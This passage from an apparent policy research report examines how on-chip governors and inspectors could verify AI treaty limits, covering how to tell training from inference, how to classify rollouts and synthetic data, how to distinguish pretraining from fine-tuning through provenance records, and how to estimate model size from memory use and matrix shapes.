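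There is some evidence that workloads can leave distinctive power patterns on other chips too. *Minos* (2026), a study of power management in research computing, recorded the power use of an AMD MI300X running a Llama model and a scientific program called LSMS. During Llama inference, power repeatedly spiked above the chip's rated limit. With LSMS, power mostly stayed near the chip's idle level of about 170 watts, with occasional large bursts. However, *Minos* did not try to detect training.

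The lack of tests on ordinary serving is a more serious gap, because serving would probably account for most of the permitted work under a treaty. Rahman and Tajdari say their tests notably omit inference for many users at once. Gargiulo and Kulp did not record any token generation. Kimpson did, but with one small model, and the day used to measure false alarms included no prompt processing. A busy commercial chip mixes prompt processing with token generation and may switch between several models. No study has measured a false-positive rate for that kind of work, so the 3.06% figure may be too high or too low for a real data center.

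The largest training runs are also far larger than any in these experiments. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs and trained models of up to 70 billion weights. Gargiulo and Kulp fine-tuned models on one GPU. Scale matters because splitting a model across many chips changes what each chip does.

The optimizer update is a good example. Take a model with 405 billion weights on 16,000 H100s, like Meta's largest Llama 3 run, and suppose that the developer divides the optimizer's data evenly among the chips. At 28 bytes of memory traffic per weight, each chip has to move

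405 × 10⁹ × 28 ÷ 16,000 ≈ 0.7 billion bytes,

which takes an H100 about 0.2 milliseconds. The same update took at least 41 milliseconds in the earlier example of a 7-billion-parameter model on a single H200. Gargiulo and Kulp's added rule averages the current over 20 milliseconds, so it would probably not register such a short dip.

Training steps can also last longer than the window. If the 16,000 chips process 16 million tokens per step at 40% of their peak speed, each step takes about six seconds. Nearly one in five five-second windows would then contain no optimizer update. A verifier could solve this with longer windows, but it would first need to know that steps in large runs can take this long.

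Large runs have other distinctive features that may make up for the loss. Chips that train together have to stop and exchange results. In the model Kimpson and colleagues used for their simulations, power falls by about 30% during these pauses, which happen roughly once a second. On a single A100, which doesn't have to wait for other chips, the rhythm of the training steps changed the power by only about 0.4%. Rahman and Tajdari also found disguised training easier to detect on several GPUs than on one, partly because of the traffic between them. Detection may therefore be easier in a frontier run than in the laboratory, but a classifier trained on single chips would have been trained on partly different signs.

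An operator's software could also falsify the telemetry, and Rahman's next experiment addresses this weakness. It will surround six RTX 3090s with external sensors, including microphones, a thermal camera, magnetic sensors and a current probe, according to *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a page on the research funding site Manifund. Because it uses only six cards, all of a consumer model that NVIDIA released in 2020, the experiment will not show whether detection works on other makers' chips or at larger scale.

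## Cases where the training or inference label is itself unclear

Researchers have to decide what counts as training before they can score a classifier. Kimpson, following Gargiulo and Kulp, counted a window as training if it contained at least one complete optimizer update, and excluded windows with only part of an update from the detection rates. This definition is based on what the chip does, though a lawmaker may care more about what the work contributes to.

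"Training" can mean an operation or a role. A chip performs the training operation if it calculates new values for a model's weights, or gradients used to update them. Loading finished weights from elsewhere does not count. A chip has a training role if its work contributes to changing some model's weights, even if another chip makes the change.

A chip can have the role of training without performing the operation, as chip 1 did in the earlier example while a developer fine-tuned the layer on chip 2. A governor with a full record can hope to observe the operation, but the role usually depends on what other machines later do with the chip's output.

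The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts any process that optimizes a model's weights as a training run, explicitly including reinforcement learning and "other search/learning methods". Because a process can involve many chips, this wording suggests classifying chips by their role in the process, but it leaves unclear which chips' arithmetic counts toward the limits.

The table applies both meanings to six kinds of work.

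| Work on the chip | Label by operation | Label by role | Could a full local record settle the role? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating outputs for reinforcement learning | Inference | Training | No, but new weights arriving are evidence |
| Running a fixed model that grades or guides another | Inference | Training | No |
| Generating text that later trains a model | Inference | Training, if someone uses it | No |
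| Testing a model during its training | Inference | Depends on how the developer uses the results | No |
| Training by trial and error, without a backward pass | Training, if the chip calculates the new weights | Training | Yes, if the chip also applies the update |
| Adjusting weights while serving a user | Training | Training | Yes, but not whether the change matters to a regulator |

### Reinforcement learning

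In reinforcement learning, a model generates outputs for scoring, called rollouts, using only forward passes. Developers often generate rollouts and update weights on separate chips so that both can continue at the same time.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one of the largest published examples, a campaign of about four weeks that produced over 100 million rollouts. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) covers a model that operates computers, and *Olmo 3* (2025) covers a family of open models. They divided their hardware as follows:

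| Run | Updating weights | Generating rollouts | Share generating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, at its largest | 1,920 GPUs | 8,576 GPUs | 82% |
| Qwen-CUA | 256 GPUs | 256 GPUs | 50% |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion weights | 8 servers | 20 servers | 71% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion weights | 2 servers | 7 servers | 78% |

In the larger Olmo 3 run, the updating chips spent 75% of their time waiting for rollouts. When generation and updates take turns, generation usually takes longer. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which generation took from roughly 70% to over 90% of each training step, although it took 49% in the paper's own main test. The share grows with answer length, and *History Rhymes* (2025) puts it above 95% when answers can run to 32,000 tokens or more.

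Most chips in such a run would therefore count as doing inference under an operation-based rule. The share of the arithmetic that the rule would miss is smaller. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) splits the total into three parts:

total FLOP = rollout FLOP + update FLOP + scoring FLOP.

By the usual estimates, generating a token takes 2 FLOP per weight and training on it takes 6. If the developer trains once on every generated token and scoring takes no compute, rollouts account for 2 ÷ (2 + 6), or 25%, of the arithmetic. Rollouts still occupy many chips because token generation is memory-bound.

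Discarded rollouts raise generation's share of a training step's arithmetic. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a step that generated 5.7 times as many rollouts as the batch size required. If the developer trained on only the planned number, and all rollouts were equally long, generation would account for about 66% of that step's arithmetic.

A run's legality can depend on whether its rollouts count as training. Suppose the updates take 9 × 10²² FLOP and the rollouts 3 × 10²². The updates alone fall below the draft treaty's cap of 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model, but the total of 1.2 × 10²³ exceeds it.

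### What reaches a rollout chip

Chips that generate rollouts run much the same software as chips that serve customers. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a rollout pool of standard vLLM servers. A program running on a CPU collects rollouts for the training chips and relays new weights to the rollout servers, so the two groups of chips don't need to communicate directly. In the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the same inference system generates rollouts and answers customers' requests.

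Gao and colleagues use spare capacity on GPUs serving one model to generate rollouts for training another. When they replayed a day of real requests, the serving GPUs used only 18.9% of their compute capacity on average. A GPU shared this way serves users and contributes to training at the same time, so no single role-based label fits it.

Gholipour and colleagues point out three distinctive features of rollout workloads: the training program controls when tasks arrive, the same tasks recur, and training requires the probability of each generated token as well as the text. But a company that summarizes documents in bulk also controls its own batches, and other users may have reasons to record probabilities.

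The best clue is the periodic arrival of new weights. Laguna's training chips send a new set after every two optimizer updates, and the rollout chips then clear their KV caches because the old weights produced the cached values. Beam's rollout chips keep the cache until the model finishes its current turn, then reprocess the whole conversation with the new weights. In the type of system that *When Shards Fly* (2026) examines, all the rollout chips stop generating while the new weights overwrite the old ones.

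Coarse telemetry could easily miss the transfer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that moving 27 gigabytes of weights over NVLink took 0.019 seconds, while generating the rollouts took about 11 seconds. Rahman and Tajdari's once-a-second telemetry doesn't include NVLink traffic. It does include traffic between the chip and its host, and the same transfer would take about a second over that link. Developers are also shrinking these transfers to save time. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reduced the data transferred by a factor of up to about 100 without changing the training results.

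A governor could learn more from copies of the memory. Gao and colleagues found that over 95% of weights keep the same value from one update to the next. Loading an unrelated model would change nearly all of them. Frequent small changes to the same weights would therefore be good evidence that someone is training the model on other chips.

Receiving each new version of a model would not show that a chip is helping to train it. A company could send each version both to chips that generate rollouts for training and to chips that serve customers. If the requests looked alike and the answers left by the same route, the records from the two kinds of chip could match.

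The label can also change from minute to minute. *Relax* (2026) describes a mode in which the same GPUs alternate between generating rollouts and updating weights. If updates took a tenth of each cycle, nine out of ten short windows would contain only inference. An operation-based rule would still identify the chip correctly if the governor monitored at least one full cycle.

### Judges, teachers and synthetic data

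Some chips contribute to training even though the weights they hold never change. In Beam's reinforcement learning, a fixed judge model reviewed some of the rollouts that had passed automated tests and could reject them before they earned a reward. The best clue available to a governor on a rollout chip is that the chip receives new weights, and the judge's chips received none.

Distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model, uses fixed models more heavily. Reflection AI used it to merge two specialist models into one. At each step, the student generated 4,096 rollouts, a specialist processed the same text, and the training program adjusted the student's weights to bring its token probabilities closer to the specialist's. The specialists provided the entire training signal, but their chips ran only forward passes. However, the chips also sent out internal results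 from which the training program could compute the probability of every possible next token. That is unusual for a chatbot service, and a governor with access to link traffic might notice it.

Distillation can also use stored text. Before the merging stage, Reflection AI fine-tuned the student on a dataset that included text the specialists had generated. Text that a model generates for training is called synthetic data, and generating it is ordinary inference.

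When a chip generates text, its operator may not yet have decided whether to use that text for training. A company could store a chatbot's answers and decide a year later to train on them. Records from the day the chip generated the answers could not include that decision, even if a verifier combined the records of every chip in the world.

The amounts can be large. Suppose a model that uses 23.4 billion weights per token, as Beam does, generates a trillion tokens, and a developer then trains a 7-billion-parameter model on them:

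generation: 2 × 23.4 × 10⁹ × 10¹² ≈ 4.7 × 10²² FLOP

training: 6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 10¹² = 4.2 × 10²² FLOP.

An operation-based count gives 4.2 × 10²² FLOP for the new model, while a role-based count gives more than twice as much.

The European Union counts compute by role for its largest models. The total under the AI Act includes compute used to generate synthetic data, even data the developer discards, but developers may leave out compute used to generate publicly available data. A governor could not apply this exception from its own record, because nothing on the chip shows whether a dataset is public. Industry has lobbied against the requirement to count synthetic data generation, arguing that developers are unlikely to use a whole synthetic dataset in the final training run.

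### Evaluation during a training run

Developers test a model repeatedly while they train it. They save a checkpoint, load it onto some chips and score its answers to a set of questions. These chips perform only inference, but like rollout chips, they periodically receive a slightly different version of the same model.

A test run on a checkpoint contributes to training if the developer uses the score to choose which checkpoint to keep or to change the learning rate, because the score then helps determine the final model. A score that only appears in a report has no effect on the weights. The chip performs the same calculations in both cases, so its record cannot show how the developer used the score. The EU lets developers leave purely diagnostic evaluations out of their count of training compute, but applying that rule also requires knowing how they used the results.

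### Training without a backward pass

Some training methods consist almost entirely of evaluation. Evolution strategies, a family of the zeroth-order methods described earlier, score many randomly altered copies of a model and move the original weights toward the changes that did well. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) gives the rule as

new weights = old weights + α × average of (score × random change),

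where α sets the size of the step and the scores are normalized, so that below-average copies count negatively.

The second chip in the earlier example had a weight of 0.5, an input of 6 and a correct answer of 4. Suppose the program tries weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which correspond to random changes of +1 and −1 on a scale of 0.1. The outputs are 3.6 and 2.4, with errors of 0.08 and 1.28. After normalization, the better copy scores +1 and the worse one −1. The average is

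(1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1)) ÷ 2 = 1,

and with α = 0.06 the weight rises to 0.56. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the same result, but this method never computed a gradient.

Until recently, most researchers doubted that this could work on large models. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reported the first successful use of it to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. *Beyond the Best Guess* describes those results as competitive with reinforcement learning in many areas, including mathematical reasoning. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) increased the number of copies per update to as many as the chip can process in one inference batch, without slowing text generation. It also found that pretraining requires large numbers of copies.

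Researchers have ordinary reasons to use evolution strategies. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses them to reward a model when its answer to a question agrees with its separate statement about whether it knows the answer. Standard training treats the two responses as unrelated examples and cannot compute a gradient across them, but evolution strategies need only a score for the pair.

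Any rule that defines training by the backward pass would miss these methods, even though that pass accounts for most of training's physical signature. A company could fine-tune a model with billions of weights without it counting as training under the rule. A rule about calculated changes to weights would cover these methods, as would the draft treaty's phrase about other search and learning methods.

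If one chip tests the copies and applies the update, its full record contains the old weights, the scores and the new weights, which is enough to identify training. A chip that only tests copies for another chip is harder to label, because it may calculate the altered weights itself but discards them after each test. The rule would have to specify whether temporary weights count.

### Weights that change while users are served

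The same question arises with test-time training, in which a model adjusts some of its weights to the text it is processing. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the usual practice of fixing a model's weights before release. Its method updates the last matrix of the feed-forward part as the model works through a text in chunks.

One reason to train a model during use is speed, because attention becomes slow for long texts. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) trains a 3-billion-parameter model on the text it is given, which compresses the text into the model's weights. With 128,000 tokens of text, this was 2.7 times as fast as full attention on an H100.

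*Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) estimates that updating every weight once on a text of 100,000 tokens takes as much arithmetic as generating about 120,000 tokens. Its method therefore updates only one group of matrices in the attention layers, which lets the program keep its KV cache.

When a chip adapts a model to one document and then restores the old weights, both meanings of training apply, since the chip calculates new weights. A governor with a full record could observe this directly, but a regulator may not care about changes that disappear when the user closes the document. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a distinction that may be closer to the regulator's concern. It treats training as a fixed cost that produces abilities the developer can use many times, and inference as a cost that recurs with each use. By that standard, temporary adaptation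 to one document resembles inference, while continual learning, where the model keeps what it has learned for later users, resembles training.

A governor could check whether the old weights return after each session. But if a copy of the changed weights had left the chip, the governor could not confirm that the changes were temporary, because whoever received the copy could keep using it.

It can also be unclear what counts as a weight. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses a fixed formula, rather than full gradient calculations, to store information from the prompt in some of the weights during use. A KV cache also stores information from the prompt and affects every later token, but filling it is not considered training. The draft treaty excludes prompting from its list of methods for creating frontier models because prompting leaves the parameters unchanged, but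 with test-time training the same prompt does change them.

Compute thresholds would remove many of these cases, but only if the rule specifies how to add up the updates. At 6 FLOP per weight per token, adapting a 3-billion-parameter model to a 128,000-token document takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, far below the draft treaty's 10²² threshold for advance approval. A popular service might process 560 billion tokens this way and reach 10²² FLOP in total. Those updates form one large run if each builds on the last, but millions of tiny runs if the weights reset for every user.

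### Choosing between operations and roles

The main argument for operation-based rules is that a governor can check them. They depend on what happens on the chip, so the label doesn't change if somebody later finds a new use for the output. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests monitoring memory for changes to weights and estimates that this could be ready in less than three years. The detection rates in experiments so far are also for operations, so a classifier that is right 98% of the time about optimizer updates could be wrong about nearly every rollout chip under a role-based rule.

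To enforce a complete ban on training, it may be enough to block the operation that calculates new weights. Rollouts, judges and synthetic data cannot change a model until some chip performs that operation. If every chip had a reliable governor that blocked it, nobody would need to identify the supporting work. This approach fails if the updates can run on chips without governors. The chips that do the updates may be a small part of the total, as in the smaller Olmo 3 run, and they need not be near the others. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in which computers around the world generated the rollouts.

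Role-based rules are closer to what lawmakers usually want to limit, the creation of more capable models. Reflection AI found that Beam kept improving with more reinforcement learning compute, and most of the chips in that campaign generated rollouts. A threshold that ignored those chips would poorly measure the effort behind the model. It would also treat two developers differently if one paid for human-written examples and the other generated the same number with a large model.

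But a role-based rule requires evidence about where outputs go and why the operator produced them, which a chip's own record cannot provide. It also requires a limit on how indirectly an output can contribute to training and still count. Almost any chatbot answer could end up in a future training dataset, so a rule that counted all of them would classify most inference as training.

A treaty could use both definitions for different purposes. Governors would detect the operation, and when operators reported a run's total compute, they would declare the supporting work, including rollouts and synthetic data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests requiring a declared training history for any model used for large-scale inference. Inspectors could then start from a model in use and ask which rollouts, teachers and datasets went into it, instead of trying to predict how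 every output will be used.

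## Telling pretraining from fine-tuning

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the same amount of training can be lawful if it creates a new model but a violation if it continues an old one. A governor that detects training on its chip must therefore also distinguish between the two. The detection experiments described earlier tested only whether a chip was training, so they provide no error rate for this distinction.

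### The same computation from a different start

Fine-tuning all of a model's weights uses the same forward pass, backward pass and optimizer update as pretraining. If the developer keeps the same batch size and text length, the program launches the same kernels on matrices of the same sizes. In the 67-million-weight layer from the earlier example, each of the three matrix products takes 1.1 trillion FLOP whether the weights are random or already trained. Power draw can vary slightly with the numbers the chip multiplies, but the amounts of arithmetic, memory and link traffic stay the same.

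Pretraining and fine-tuning differ in whether the weights started out random or came from an existing model, and much of the weights' earlier training may have taken place on other chips. Developers tend to choose different settings and data for the two kinds of training, which gives a governor some clues, but the training method doesn't require them to.

### LoRA leaves a different pattern

LoRA is easier to recognize because, as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes, only a small adapter changes. In the example layer, the program would leave the weight matrix W alone and train two thin matrices, A (4,096 × 16) and B (16 × 16,384). The layer's output becomes

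Y = XW + XAB.

The developer chooses the narrow dimension, which is 16 here. Together A and B have 327,680 weights, about 0.5% as many as W. If a 7-billion-parameter model had adapters in the same proportion throughout, the program would train about 34 million weights. At 16 bytes each, these would need about 0.5 gigabytes on top of the 14 gigabytes for the fixed model. Full training would need 112 gigabytes.

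A governor could check the launch log for multiplications with one very small dimension and for the absence of a weight gradient the size of W. The narrow multiplications alone don't show training, because serving software also runs models with adapters. Comparing copies of the memory taken at two different times would distinguish training from serving, because this kind of training changes A and B but not W.

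This pattern is strong evidence of fine-tuning, since a developer who froze random weights would leave most of the model untrained. Full fine-tuning doesn't produce the pattern either, so its absence is not evidence of pretraining.

### Clues for full training

A governor that could read the chip's memory before the first update could check the starting weights for signs that they have already been trained. Software usually fills a new model's matrices with random numbers of a set spread and sets some other weights to exactly 0 or 1. Training disturbs both patterns. But Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, warn that statistical tests for randomness are loose enough for a dishonest developer to exploit. An honest developer may also build a new model partly from an older one's weights.

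The starting loss, meaning the average error on the first batches, is a clearer sign. An untrained model has no reason to prefer one token over another. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, as in Llama 3, it gives each a probability of about 1/128,256, so the error is

ln(128,256) ≈ 11.8.

A trained model's loss on ordinary text is roughly 2, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.14 for the correct token, while the loss of a model with random weights starts near 11.8. One batch would be enough to tell these apart. A loss of 2 at the first step rules out random weights. A loss near 11.8 is less conclusive, because a developer who gives an old model a new vocabulary has to train a new output layer, and the loss can start high even though the other layers are already trained. The governor also has to measure the loss early in pretraining, before it falls, and on the right chips, because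 when developers divide a model by layers, only the chips with the final layers compute the loss.

The learning rate may be visible in the arguments of the optimizer's kernels. In pretraining, developers typically raise it over the first steps and then lower it over the rest of the run. They usually fine-tune with a lower maximum rate. But developers can choose any schedule, and a few hours of records would cover only a small part of a long one.

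A run's duration doesn't reliably distinguish pretraining from fine-tuning. Pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about four hours on 16 H100s at half their peak speed. Reflection AI's reinforcement learning for Beam, which trained an existing model, lasted about four weeks.

The training data can also help, because pretraining uses mostly broad collections of text, while fine-tuning sets often pair requests with good answers, and the program may calculate the error only on the answers. To use this clue, a governor would have to turn token numbers back into text and judge its content, which would intrude on the owner's secrets. The evidence would still be ambiguous, because developers also put questions and answers into pretraining data.

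### Runs that fit neither description

Several ordinary kinds of training fall between a fresh start and a typical fine-tuning run:

- Developers resume pretraining from a checkpoint after a hardware failure or a move to other chips.
- In continued pretraining, they train a finished model on a large amount of new text, for example in another language.
- In mid-training, they follow the main pretraining stage with a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture, often rich in mathematics and code.

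The table shows what a governor would typically find at the start of each.

| Run | Weights | Loss | Learning rate | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pretraining | Random | About 11.8 | Rises from near zero | Broad text |
| Resumed pretraining | Trained | About 2 | Continues from its last value | Broad text |
| Continued pretraining | Trained | About 2, or higher on unfamiliar text | Often rises again | New text, broad or specialized |
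| Mid-training | Trained | About 2 | Often falls toward zero | Selected text, mathematics, code |
| Full fine-tuning | Trained | About 2 or lower | Often rises briefly to a low maximum | Examples of desired answers |

The clues can clearly distinguish only pretraining from scratch, and only if the governor was present when the run started. They are much weaker evidence that a run starting from trained weights is fine-tuning.

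The optimizer's stored averages normally start at zero in a new run, so a program that loads non-zero averages is probably resuming an earlier run. But a developer can reset the averages when resuming a run, or load them along with an old model when starting a new one.

### Identical records, different histories

Suppose a data center receives a checkpoint containing a model's weights and optimizer averages, and trains the model on another 500 billion tokens. In situation A, the developer started the run from random weights last month and moved it to this data center after a fault. In situation B, another company finished the model two years ago, and the new owner is fine-tuning all its weights. The checkpoint, the data, their order and the learning rate are the same in both.

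Every chip in the data center then has the same record in A as in B, from the arrival of the checkpoint to the final weights. No chip in A therefore has local knowledge that it is pretraining, because its record also fits B. Pooling the records of all the chips would not help.

A governor that was present from the beginning of a run can tell pretraining from fine-tuning if its chip logged the random initial weights and every later update. After a pause, the governor can check that the chip got back the same shard by hashing it and comparing the result with the hash from before the pause. If the run moves to other chips, their governors need a trustworthy account of the earlier training.

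### Shavit's scheme for recording a model's history

A provenance record, which documents the history of a set of weights back to its random start, would supply that account. Shavit worked out how chips, developers and inspectors could maintain one:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware briefly pauses the chip, copies its shard of the weights and computes a hash of the copy. The moments have to be unpredictable so that nobody can prepare for them.
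2. The copy goes to storage that the developer controls. The hash, which serves as a fingerprint, stays on the chip or goes to a server that the verifier trusts.
3. For every run, the developer keeps a training transcript. It contains the settings, the data in order of use, and checkpoints from along the way.
4. Inspectors select chips at random, read their fingerprints and ask for the matching weights and transcripts.
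5. The verifier picks some pairs of neighboring checkpoints and repeats the training between them. Hardware noise makes an exact match unlikely, so the repeated weights only have to come close to the declared ones.

The fingerprints can be infrequent. Shavit's calculations assume one per chip every ten days. At that rate, the 2,048 GPUs that trained DeepSeek-V3 for 56 days would have produced about 11,500. Shavit estimates that inspectors would need about 29 chip inspections a year at an owner with 1,000 chips, or about 2,980 at an owner with 100,000, to have a 90% chance of finding evidence of a run the size of Google's PaLM (2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP) within 30 days of its end. Monitoring the whole world for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP might take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021.

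A fingerprint is almost useless without a transcript. An inspector with one shard doesn't know the rest of the weights, or even how many other shards there are, so they can't tell a large run from a small one. Developers would therefore have to keep transcripts of their small runs too.

The scheme also needs a rule about starting weights, or a developer could report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. Shavit proposes generating every run's initial weights from a short number, called a seed, with a publicly known procedure that the verifier can repeat to check the weights. A treaty that allowed fine-tuning could also accept a transcript that starts from an earlier model's weights, as long as that model had a transcript leading back to a seed. The two situations above would then be easy to tell apart, since only the chain in B passes through a finished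 model before reaching a seed.

Models trained before the scheme began would have no transcripts. States could register the fingerprints of existing models on an agreed date, but they could not be sure that every owner had declared every model. Repeating parts of a run also requires computers that both sides trust, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order".

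### Proving which data a model learned from

Shavit left open how to make a transcript hard to fake. Choi and colleagues addressed this problem with a set of tests that they call proof of training data. Their main test relies on the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just learned. They measure

memorization = average error on held-out text − error on the training passage.

Researchers trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, memorization of each stretch of data was highest in the checkpoint saved right after the model trained on it. If a developer invents a checkpoint or names the wrong data, this peak should be missing. The effect also appeared in the Pythia family of open models, and was clearer at 1 billion weights than at 70 million.

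Testing 1% of the data this way would take about 1.3% of the compute of the original run. The tests exposed false transcripts that left out part of a model's history, the kind of deception that matters most for telling pretraining from fine-tuning. They did not reveal undeclared extra data, because the verifier cannot test for memorization of text it doesn't have. Repeating the affected part of the run did reveal the extra data, though a modest addition confined to a few segments could still go undetected.

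Choi and colleagues also tie the starting weights to the declared data. The developer hashes every item in the dataset, combines the hashes into a seed, and uses the seed to generate both the initial weights and the order of the data, so changing one bit of the data changes both. This prevents a developer from choosing convenient starting weights. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust to manage training data, raises the same concern, since a developer could train on a private dataset first and on the trust's data afterwards.

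The method cannot fix the data order in advance for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of the data during the run. It therefore does not cover a large part of current post-training. The method also requires the developer to show the verifier its data, weights and code.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records every update instead of occasional checkpoints. Each entry contains fingerprints of the weights and optimizer averages before and after the update, along with hashes of the data. The entries form a signed chain, so the end of one update has to match the start of the next. The system also repeats a random sample of updates to check that they followed the declared procedure. If it repeats 1% of them, it has a more than 99% chance of catching at least one of 500 false updates.

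In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, the system detected nearly all undeclared changes to the training data that were large enough to matter for poisoning, which means deliberately corrupting a model through that data. With the model split across two H100s, the system made training take at most 19% longer and use at most 11% more memory. This setup is still far smaller than a frontier run with thousands of chips.

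The chain begins with weights that the verifier must already have. It can show that nothing undeclared happened after that point, but the verifier needs a seed or an earlier chain to show that the starting weights were random. Liu and Sharma also assume that the trainer cannot alter the program that signs the entries. If an on-chip governor signed them, the chain would depend on the security of the hardware instead.

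Zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the underlying data, could protect the developer's secrets better. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies them to adapter training. Its proofs show that the developer used only permitted data and did not skip or reorder updates, while keeping the examples and gradients hidden.

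*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that a committed set of weights reaches a claimed score on chosen text. The proof can confirm how well a model performs without repeating its training, but a model trained from scratch and a fine-tuned one could both reach the same score. A proof of provenance has to cover the path from the starting weights to the final ones.

That takes a lot of computation. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, each update of a model with 7 billion weights would take more than ten minutes.

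### A European rule that depends on a model's past

The European Union already has a legal threshold that can't be applied without this kind of history. Under the AI Act, the company that develops a general-purpose model has duties as its provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. Its duties then cover only the modification and include documenting the changes and the new training data.

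The European Commission (2025) treats the original developer differently in its guidelines, counting everything the developer does after the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. It defines that run as the foundational one, which uses a large amount of data to build general capabilities. This definition depends on the run's purpose and its place in the model's history, and a chip cannot determine either from its current work.

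DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. An outside company that spent 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on further training would become a provider, because it would exceed one-third of the original compute, or about 1.3 × 10²⁴. If DeepSeek did the same training, the result would still count as the same model, even though every chip's record could be identical in both cases. If the outside company instead spent 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a model that had taken 10²⁵ to train, it would stay below the one-third threshold of about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

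To apply the rule, a regulator has to know which model supplied the starting weights, who developed it and how much compute was used to train it. Governors could help measure the compute used in the new training, but the figure for the original model has to come from its developer's records. A transcript linking the modified weights to the original ones would also stop a company from presenting a modified model as a new one, or a new model as a modified one.

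The one-third rule appears to be unchanged as of December 2026. The EU amended the AI Act in July, but the amendments listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) do not affect the rule. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines are not legally binding, but they guide the Commission's enforcement. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, and the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

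## Inferring the size of a model from one chip

To enforce a cap on model size, a governor has to estimate how many weights a model has. This is easiest when the whole model fits on the governor's own chip, because the governor can, at least in principle, inspect all of it. Even then, the quickest measurement, memory use, gives only a rough estimate.

### Bounds from memory

Suppose a governor knows that weights fill 64 gigabytes of its chip's memory. The number of weights is

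weights = bits of memory ÷ bits per weight,

so the answer depends on the number format.

| Bits per weight | Weights in 64 GB |
|---|---|
| 16 | 32 billion |
| 8 | 64 billion |
| 4 | 128 billion |
| 4.25 | 120 billion |

The last row allows for the scaling numbers that most 4-bit formats store alongside the weights. One common format adds 8 bits for every block of 32 weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, uses this format for most of its 117 billion weights and takes up about 65 gigabytes. A governor that assumed 16 bits per weight would estimate that the model has about 33 billion weights.

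With telemetry alone, the governor couldn't determine that the 64 gigabytes were weights. The reading includes the KV cache and any memory the serving software has reserved, and two small models on the same chip can produce the same total as one large model. The governor could calculate only the maximum number of weights that would fit on the chip. At 4 bits per weight, that is 160 billion for an 80-gigabyte H100 and 576 billion for a 288-gigabyte Rubin GPU.

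A model can exceed even this maximum if the program keeps part of it in the host's memory and copies it to the chip as needed. At 128 gigabytes a second, fetching 400 gigabytes of weights takes more than three seconds. That is too slow for a chatbot that fetches them for every token, but it might be acceptable for processing large batches of documents. Heavy traffic from the host would be a sign that a program is doing this.

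A governor with more access can narrow the range. It can compare copies of the memory taken at different times to separate a serving program's weights, which stay the same, from the cache, which keeps changing. It can usually tell the number format from the kernels, since their code has to convert the stored bits into numbers.

### Size from matrix shapes

The launch log gives a more precise estimate, because the sizes of the matrices depend on the model's design. The most important design parameter is the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token between layers. Each multiplication in the log has three dimensions: the number of tokens, the number of inputs and the number of outputs. The number of tokens changes from batch to batch, but the numbers of inputs and outputs stay the same and are the dimensions of the weight matrix.

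Meta's Llama 3 8B, a smaller version of the 405-billion-weight model, fits easily on one chip. Each of its layers performs the same series of multiplications.

| Part of the layer | Weight matrices | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, first step | One of 4,096 × 4,096 and two of 4,096 × 1,024 | 25.2 million |
| Attention, last step | One of 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Feed-forward part | Two of 4,096 × 14,336 and one of 14,336 × 4,096 | 176.2 million |
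| Whole layer | | 218.1 million |

The feed-forward part has three matrices instead of the two described earlier, which is a common variation. The series repeats 32 times in each forward pass, so the governor can infer that the model has 32 layers:

32 × 218.1 million ≈ 6.98 billion weights.

After the last layer, multiplying by a 4,096 × 128,256 matrix gives a score to every token in the vocabulary. This matrix adds 0.53 billion weights, bringing the count to 7.5 billion, while the true total is 8.03 billion. The missing weights are in a table that gives each token its starting list of numbers. The program looks up rows in this table instead of multiplying by it, so a count based on multiplications leaves it out.

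Repetition can also be misleading, because some models run the same layer several times to save memory. A model that used one layer 32 times would produce the same series of shapes as a model with 32 separate layers, but would have only 218 million weights in its layers. The launch arguments would distinguish the two models, because they include the memory addresses of the matrices.

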